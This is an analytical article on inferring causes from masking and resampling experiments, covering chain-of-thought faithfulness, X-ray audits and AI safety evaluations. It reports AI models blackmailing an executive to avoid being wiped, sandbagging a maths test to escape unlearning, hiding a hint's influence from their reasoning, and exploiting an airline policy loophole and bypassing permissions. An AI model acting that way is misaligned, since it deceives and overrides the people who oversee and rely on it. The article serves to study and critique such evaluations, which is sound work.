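Macar and colleagues applied this method to a scenario adapted from 2025 Anthropic research. An AI system called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it in about seven minutes. Other emails show that Johnson is having an affair. Models often respond by threatening to expose him, and their reasoning often includes sentences like "My primary goal is survival." A reader might conclude from such sentences that a wish to survive causes the blackmail.

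One study collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek-R1. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and the sentences by function.

Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. All types of sentence scored about the same on the first measure of importance. On the second, self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, while plans, such as a proposal to email Johnson and threaten him, scored higher. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations after the fact than causes of the decision.

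If half of the continuations end in blackmail, these scores of 0.001 to 0.003 correspond to a change of about two to four percentage points. With 100 continuations on each side, chance alone would give an average score of about 0.01, so the result is consistent with the sentence having no effect.

The high score for plans is harder to interpret, because keeping only the runs in which an idea never returns selects unusual runs. Suppose replacing a sentence has no effect, and half of the continuations end in blackmail either way. The continuations divide into two groups of 50:

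| Group | Ends in blackmail | Returns to the idea | Kept | Blackmail among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to threats | 45 | 40 | 10 | 9 |
| Turns to persuasion | 5 | 10 | 40 | 4 |

The filter keeps 50 continuations. If returning to the idea is unrelated to the outcome within each group, 13 of the 50, or 26%, end in blackmail. The importance score would then be 0.12, even though the sentence had no effect. This problem is worst for plans. A run that never includes a plan to threaten Johnson is unlikely to end in a threat, so a sentence stating such a plan would score highly even if that particular sentence made no difference.

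The same bias makes the low score for self-preservation more convincing. If runs that mention survival are also more likely to end in blackmail, the filter should exaggerate the effect of sentences about survival, yet the measured effect was close to zero. The filter could hide a real increase only by lowering the blackmail rate by about the same amount. The labels don't bias the score downward either, because plans that emphasise survival counted as self-preservation.

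Removing the sentences doesn't remove the motive. The emails about the wipe are still in the prompt, and a tendency to resist shutdown could come from training and affect the model's choice of plan without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation. They consider it suggestive because a model working through a complicated situation often has to write its goals down to use them. That argument is reasonable for goals that need several steps of planning, but weaker for a simple preference that decides between two plans.

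As in the shutdown scenario with the maths problems, changing the prompt so that the wipe affects another system instead of Alex would test the motive more directly.

### Sentences the model could have written

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. Off-policy insertions were sentences the model would probably not have written at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or took them from another model or from a different place in the same model's reasoning. For on-policy insertions, the model wrote many possible next sentences, and the researchers chose those that expressed the intended idea.

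The off-policy insertions barely changed how often the models used blackmail. The on-policy insertions had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail in some cases. The table shows what happened immediately after the insertion.

| Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, plan kept | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
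| From the same model, elsewhere | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored the on-policy sentences less than half as often. But they changed their plans at nearly the same rate after all four kinds of insertion, so the immediate response doesn't explain the large difference in blackmail. The pattern reversed on maths problems, where resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. The advantage of on-policy sentences may therefore depend on the task.

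Handwritten and resampled sentences can also differ in content. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere, while a resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the sentence before it. Resampled sentences may have more effect partly because their objections are more specific. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent construct sentences using the model's log-probabilities. These still had less effect than resampled ones, so a high probability isn't enough to match their effect.

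The selection problem that affects the second version of importance arises only when researchers select runs by what the model writes after the inserted sentence. Choosing which resampled sentence to insert doesn't cause it, because a language model's next words depend only on the text so far, not on how many candidates the researchers rejected.

### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

A motive can affect a chain of thought without appearing in it. Researchers show this by adding a hint that suggests an answer to a question, then checking whether the model's answer changes and whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

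Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young also reports that three automatic methods of judging acknowledgement gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

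Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. They used multiple-choice questions with a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B choose the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that chain, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

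With the hint removed, the share of continuations that reached the answer it had suggested rose as the model received more of the chain, usually gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The written reasoning could therefore pass on the bias without the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint seems to influence many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when a hint was present.

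The gradual rise in B's probability may not be specific to hints. Any chain of reasoning that ends at B should make B more likely as the model receives more of it. A useful control would transplant chains from runs that chose B without a hint. If B's probability rose in the same way, the rise would reflect how reasoning leads to an answer in general, rather than how a hint biases it.

In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. Differences in the kinds of sentences in its reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men, although models almost never mention race or gender in such reasoning. This figure comes from a regression, so it doesn't establish that the sentences caused the decisions. Macar and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting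 a decision and causing it with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no." It precedes a refusal 99% of the time, but resampling shows that writing it has almost no effect, because the decision is already clear from the text before it.

Reasoning can also correct a prompt instead of passing on its bias. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot and writes a plan before it acts. Swapping an object's name in the instruction lowered the success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%. Keeping the faulty instruction but inserting reasoning that fitted the original instruction raised the rate to 59.3%. The written plan clearly affects the robot's actions, but so does the instruction, since a correct plan recovered only a little more than half of the loss. The researchers had predicted a nearly full recovery.

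### Text edits and internal swaps

When a text edit changes the answer, the model may have relied on the original step, or it may be reacting to the new text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with activation patching, which changes the model's internal activity without changing the visible text. A tester runs the model on an altered input, saves the activations at chosen words, and inserts them at the matching words in a run on the original input.

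The researchers' puzzles used invented names, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Each prompt listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model had to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each name. For each step, the researchers built a version in which one fact led to a different name and therefore to a different final answer. The test is strict because the answer has to change to the one they predicted.

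| Change | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| New name written into the reasoning | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Activations swapped at the written name | 76.9% | 54.8% |

For Qwen3-4B, inserting the same activations at a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, so the effect depends on changing the right words. The smaller model's rate for swaps fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%.

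Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much models rely on their written steps, and recommend treating the results as upper bounds. On matched cases, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after swapping the activations at the written name. But the swap may miss real reliance. When they swapped the activations for the fact in the prompt, which the model must use because the names are invented, the model gave the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. If the swap at the written name misses a similar share, correcting for this would raise its rate from 76.9% to 76.9/83, or about 93%, which is higher than the rate for text edits.

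This correction is rough because after a swap in the prompt, the model has to write the whole chain again and can make other mistakes. A swap at one layer also leaves the original name in the layers below it, where the model can still use it when processing later words. The two methods do give different results, but these results don't show which method is closer to the truth.

The puzzles are also unusually simple. Each step is a single name, and the prompt tells the model to write every step down in a fixed format. In ordinary reasoning, a step may combine several ideas, repeat an earlier step or have no obvious replacement. Both models are small and come from the same family.

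### Does the effect depend on the task or the position?

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems in seven kinds of task. They inserted a flawed argument, written by OpenAI's o3, at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count a result as faithful if it meets three conditions. The model's original reasoning and answer must agree. Its new reasoning and answer must also agree, or openly explain any change of position. Finally, the flawed argument must change the position in the new reasoning or the answer.

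By this definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Results were faithful 24% of the time for writing code, 28% for maths and 70% for legal questions. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, not from a lack of influence. Models often corrected the flaw without saying so.

The 2023 tests found the strongest dependence on reasoning in AQuA's algebra problems, while RFEval gave low scores in maths and code, but the two studies measure different things. The older model couldn't solve many of the algebra problems without reasoning, so cutting the chain changed its answers. In RFEval, a model can count as faithful if it follows a bad argument to a wrong answer, but not if it openly rejects the argument and returns to its original position, because the argument has then changed neither its reasoning nor its answer. Plausible wrong arguments are harder to make in maths and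 code, so low scores there may partly reflect an ability to resist bad arguments.

An unannounced correction is still a problem for someone monitoring the reasoning, because the text supports one answer and the model gives another. Training may make these mismatches more common. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to training on worked examples lowered the share of faithful results from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another.

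Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how the effect varies along the chain. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the percentage drop in the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. On maths word problems, that preference fell by 97% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. On a logic task, it fell by 21% for Llama but rose by 52% for Gemma, which was 99% accurate with its reasoning intact. Gemma clearly didn't need the deleted steps on that task, and they may have made it less certain.

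Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and suggest that models could skip the steps after the peak. The range in their table is wider: the peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on the word problems, but at the last of 16 steps on the logic task for two of the three models, leaving no later steps to skip. Nikankin and colleagues found little correlation between a step's position and its importance, but they had already discarded everything after the point where the model could answer, so they would have missed a decline near the end.

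Ye and colleagues' design also combines the effect of corrupting a step with the effect of removing all the later ones. They acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model barely relies on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. They suggest replacing the step and keeping the rest of the chain. But the later steps would often contain the original result, so the model could recover the answer from them and the corrupted step would again seem unimportant. If the model rewrites the later steps instead, it can't recover the answer from the original ones, but it might correct the mistake.

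## Turning a masking result into a safety claim

A masking test produces a number, such as the share of X-rays whose diagnosis changes when a tester covers the hospital's marker. The safety claim based on that number is usually broader, for example that the model relies on the marker, or that it doesn't. The table lists five common claims, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

| Claim | Further evidence needed | What would defeat it |
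|---|---|---|
| This output changed under this replacement | Repeated runs, if the model's answers vary | The unedited input gives the same change when rerun |
| Outputs on inputs like these depend on the feature | A random sample of such inputs, control masks, a second replacement | Control masks do as much, or the effect vanishes on new inputs |
| The feature is the main ground | Comparable changes to rival features, and a test with only this feature left | A rival has as large an effect |
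| The model does not use the feature | Many trials, realistic swaps, joint removal of possible duplicates | One reproducible change that the feature causes |
| The model acted for this reason | Edits for which rival reasons predict different behaviour | A rival reason predicts the results equally well |

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn against using evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. They discuss edits to a model's internal activity, but the warning also applies to edits to its inputs. If an edit makes a model refuse harmful requests, the tester has shown that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new attacks.

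Joshi and colleagues treat claims about a single case as the hardest to establish, because normally nobody can observe the same case both with and without a change. With a fixed image classifier, the tester can do this by running it on the same picture with and without the mask. But a language model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same input, so even the weakest claim in the table needs many runs.

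Extending a masking result from one output to similar inputs requires controls and fresh data. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a related test, which switches off one component of a small language model at a time. It concludes that neither a positive nor a null result is "self-certifying". The tester must check that the edit did what was intended, use a measure that isn't already near its maximum or minimum, and compare the result with matched controls on data not used to choose the component. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* shows why fresh data matter. The researcher had attributed an effect of 22 percentage points in one model to its remarks about being tested, but the effect disappeared in a new sample planned in advance.

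These requirements suggest a procedure:

1. Before the test, write down the claim, the inputs it covers and the result that would defeat it.
2. Search for suspicious features on one set of inputs and measure their effects on another.
3. Run each input intact, with the feature masked, and with an equal-sized mask elsewhere. Record raw scores as well as labels.
4. Repeat with a different replacement and, if possible, a realistic swap.
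5. Remove suspected duplicates together.
6. Report the size of the effect with an interval, and name the model, the change and the inputs in the same sentence.

To judge a published claim, a reader can find the row in the table that matches its wording and check whether the report contains the evidence listed there.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are invented. A model labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "healthy", and a tester suspects that it uses the marker that hospital A prints in the corner. Painting the marker black changes the label on 18% of 500 scans. Painting a random patch of the same size black changes it on 12% of another 500. The excess is 6 percentage points, and its standard error is:

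√(0.18 × 0.82 / 500 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 0.0225

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.25, or about 1.6 to 10.4 points. The marker probably has some effect, but it could be very small. Reporting only the 18% would have made the effect look three times as large as the 6-point excess.

The tester would have learnt more by using both masks on the same 500 scans. Some scans are borderline and change label under almost any mask, and two separate groups may contain different numbers of them. With the same scans, those that change under both masks cancel out. Suppose the marker mask changes 90 labels, the random mask changes 60, and 40 scans are in both groups. Then 50 scans change only with the marker mask and 20 only with the random one. The excess is still (50 − 20)/500, or 6 points, but the standard error is now:

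√(50 + 20 − (50 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 0.0165

The interval narrows to between 2.8 and 9.2 points, even with half as many scans. If borderline scans were no more common than chance, the overlap would be about 11 scans instead of 40, and pairing would not narrow the interval.

The tester then makes three more comparisons on these scans. The random patches now go in the margins of each scan, because a patch over the lungs would hide real signs of disease.

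| Change | Labels changed | Control | Labels changed | Excess in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker blurred | 9% | Random patch blurred | 4% | 5 (2.5 to 7.5) |
| Marker swapped for hospital B's | 7% | Marker swapped for another copy of hospital A's | 1% | 6 (3.8 to 8.2) |
| Marker and text strip blurred | 19% | Two random patches blurred | 5% | 14 (10.5 to 17.5) |

The intervals assume that 12, 3 and 15 scans respectively change under both the edit and its control.

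Blurring changes far fewer labels than black paint does, but the excess is almost the same, so the colour of the paint doesn't explain the excess. The swap is the most informative comparison because both versions contain an edited marker and differ only in which hospital the marker indicates. Of the 35 labels that change, 31 go from "pneumonia" to "healthy", as we would expect if the model relied on the marker and hospital B sent few pneumonia cases to the training set.

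The text strip runs along the edge of the film and also differs between hospitals. Blurring it alone gives an excess of only 1 point. The two separate effects add up to 6 points, but blurring both regions together gives 14, so when only one was blurred, the model could still partly rely on the other.

The evidence supports this statement: "On 500 X-rays from hospital A, replacing the hospital's marker with hospital B's changed this model's diagnosis more often than replacing it with a copy of the original, by 6 percentage points (95% interval 3.8 to 8.2). Blurring the marker and the text strip together changed the diagnosis more often than blurring random patches, by 14 percentage points (95% interval 10.5 to 17.5)."

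A shorter version would be that the model's diagnoses of such scans depend partly on the hospital's markings. If the 500 scans are a random sample of hospital A's, this also applies to hospital A's other scans, but not to a third hospital's. The evidence doesn't show that the model relies mainly on the markings, since 81% of the diagnoses stayed the same when both were removed. To find out how much harm the markings do, the tester would have to compare the changed labels with the patients' true diagnoses.

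### Claims that a model does not use a feature

Suppose instead that the tester swaps the marker on 300 independent scans and no label changes. If the swap changed 1% of labels in general, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 scans would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The result therefore can't rule out a true rate of just under 1% at the usual 95% level. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The same calculation applies to the repeated direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A hospital with 100,000 scans a year could still have nearly 1,000 diagnoses that depend on the marker. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scans without a change.

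The scans must also be independent. Three hundred scans from 30 patients carry less information than 300 from different patients, because scans of the same person tend to give the same result. The limit covers only the inputs and changes tested. A model whose output doesn't change when hospital A's marker is swapped for hospital B's may still respond to hospital C's, or it may have used the text strip throughout.

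Comparing only labels can also miss an effect. If the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.999 and a marker lowers it to 0.90, the label stays the same, but the marker could change the label on a less clear scan, so the tester should keep the raw scores.

Finding no excess over a control is even weaker evidence. If the marker mask and the random mask each changed 12% of labels in separate groups of 500, the difference would be zero, give or take about 4 points. The tester could say that any excess is probably below 4 points, but not that there is none.

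A developer can also build a model to behave differently on masked inputs, so audits of this kind assume an honest developer.

### Small samples and selected results

With language models, chance variation between responses adds to the uncertainty. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of random numbers produced by a piece of code as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

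Thirty responses are enough to show an effect that large, but not smaller ones. Karvonen and colleagues counted a shift of at least 50 percentage points as an effect and a shift of at most 15 as no effect. With rates near one half and 30 responses per version, the 95% interval is about 25 points either way, so an observed shift of 15 is compatible with a true shift of 40. The thresholds suit their purpose of testing whether other systems could predict the results of edits, but they would be far too loose for a claim that a model ignores something.

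Selecting the largest results makes small samples more misleading. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this distorted one of OpenAI's safety evaluations. The evaluation runs a model on each problem 30 times without an intervention, such as a hint, and 30 times with one. It then measures how well a monitor reading the chain of thought detects the behaviour that the intervention caused. OpenAI originally kept every problem on which the behaviour became more common, which by chance includes about half of the problems where the intervention had no effect.

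Requiring the increase to exceed 1.96 standard errors removes most of these, but inflates the rest. With rates near one half, an increase must reach about 25 percentage points to pass. Among 1,000 problems with no real effect, roughly 25 would pass by chance, and each would appear to show a large effect. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the other 40% to measure them. They still drop problems whose second estimate isn't positive. This brings back some upward bias, but it affects only about a dozen of the 1,000 problems instead of about 500.

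The correction changed a safety conclusion in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. Late in a training run, the sandbagging had mostly disappeared, and the monitor was being scored on chance errors. This made the monitor seem to get worse, as if the model were learning to hide its reasoning. With the new method, too few problems qualify for a reliable result after about step 600. OpenAI used this method when it added monitorability results to existing system cards (documents that describe a model's capabilities and safety tests), including those for GPT-5 thinking and GPT-5.4 thinking.

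### Main grounds and reasons

*Why did my model do that?* investigates why models take worrying or surprising actions. In one scenario, the open model Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors for money. It finds a file showing that the company's main client uses the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers changed the target of the surveillance from people to vehicles, the rate fell to 35%. Most other single edits lowered it by about 10 points, and several edits together lowered it to about 3%.

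The results show that surveilling people instead of vehicles raised disclosure to investors from 35% to 65%, but they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that ethical concern was the main driver. Changing the recipient had a larger effect, with the model disclosing the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board and 11% of emails to landlords. Which factor appears to be the main one therefore depends on which changes the tester compares. The switch to vehicles may also have removed a legal worry, since the model often presumed that the original surveillance was unlawful.

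Stronger factors can also hide the effect of weaker ones. Moving the company's work from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other grounds for disclosure, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%.

To show why a model behaved as it did, researchers need an edit that separates one possible motive from another. In a second scenario, a model taking a maths test reads that scoring above 50% will lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have thought that the user wanted low scores. When the researchers rewrote the materials to rule out the second explanation, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3. They concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour.

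That conclusion is plausible, but the edits may have done more than clarify the user's wishes. One edit moved the warning into a list of changes marked as removed, which could have made the threat seem less real. A simpler edit, which only added that the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability, left R1's rate at 34.9%. In some of those runs, R1 acknowledged the new sentence and then reasoned that it still had to avoid unlearning, which is consistent with both self-preservation and confusion. As in the shutdown and blackmail scenarios, a cleaner test would keep the warning as it was but apply the penalty to a different model.

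Reading the model's reasoning, as the researchers did here, helps show whether an edit changed how the model interpreted the situation. The reasoning alone can't establish the motive, because a motive may never appear in the text.

### Claims in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) makes claims about what the model did and why. In a simulated airline service, the rules forbade changes to the cheapest tickets. The model found that it could upgrade a customer's cabin first and then change the flight. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of a follow-up test, in which the behaviour stopped when the company reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent "any path to modification".

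This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the wording of the policy, because the edit is realistic and doesn't change the customer or the task. How much we can trust "stopped" depends on the number of runs. With zero cases in 20 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Anthropic also writes that the behaviour "appeared to be driven by empathy", citing the model's reasoning. The rewording doesn't test this, because a model that sympathised with customers but obeyed clear rules would stop using the loophole, and so would one that had read the original rules literally. To separate the two, Anthropic could keep the original policy and vary the customer's situation, for example by comparing someone travelling to a funeral with someone who wants to start a holiday later. If the model used the loophole equally often for both, empathy would be a poor explanation.

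Another problem is that removing a whole system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation, doesn't show which part of the prompt mattered. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic found that certain mental-health failures occurred mainly when there was no system prompt, and reduced them on its own website by strengthening the prompt there. This supports a claim about the prompt as a whole. To attribute the improvement to the new safety instructions, a tester would have to delete only those and keep the rest, including the description of the model's role.

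System cards also describe what a model knew or believed. In a 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is "aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive, based on analyses of the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such statements often imply an untested prediction. For example, the claim that a model viewed a bypass of its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have gone ahead without that belief. They recommend testing this by changing the prompt or the internal activity, though they acknowledge that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates one belief. In their experiments, three tools for reading internal activity did not help another model predict the effects of prompt edits better than the transcript alone.

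### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using attribution scores should report, though they don't present the list as an agreed standard. The hospital audit shows that the list also works for a plain masking test.

| Item | Entry for the hospital audit |
|---|---|
| Model, training and output | Version of the classifier, its training hospitals, and the predicted label with its raw score |
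| Feature units and display | Two rectangles, the marker and the text strip; no heat map |
| Reference | Black, blur and hospital B's marker |
| Meaning of absence | The replacement ignores the rest of the picture |
| Combinations tested | Each region alone, then both |
| Mathematical guarantees | None that the effects add up to a total |
| Sampling and uncertainty | 500 scans, the random seed for the control patches, 95% intervals |
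| Sanity check | The excess vanishes when random weights replace the learned ones |
| Faithfulness or stability | An excess of 5 to 6 points for the marker under three replacements |
| Known failure modes | Other traces of the hospital, such as image contrast, may remain |

It is easier to name a failure mode than to test for it. One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports, on a credit model, notes that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect. Replacing both columns together would show how large the understatement is.

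The list doesn't cover the control masks, how the tester chose the feature, or the wording of the conclusion. A masking audit should add all three. A marker that the tester suspected in advance needs less evidence than one chosen because it had the largest effect among 200 regions, and a reader can't tell from the final table which kind a marker is.
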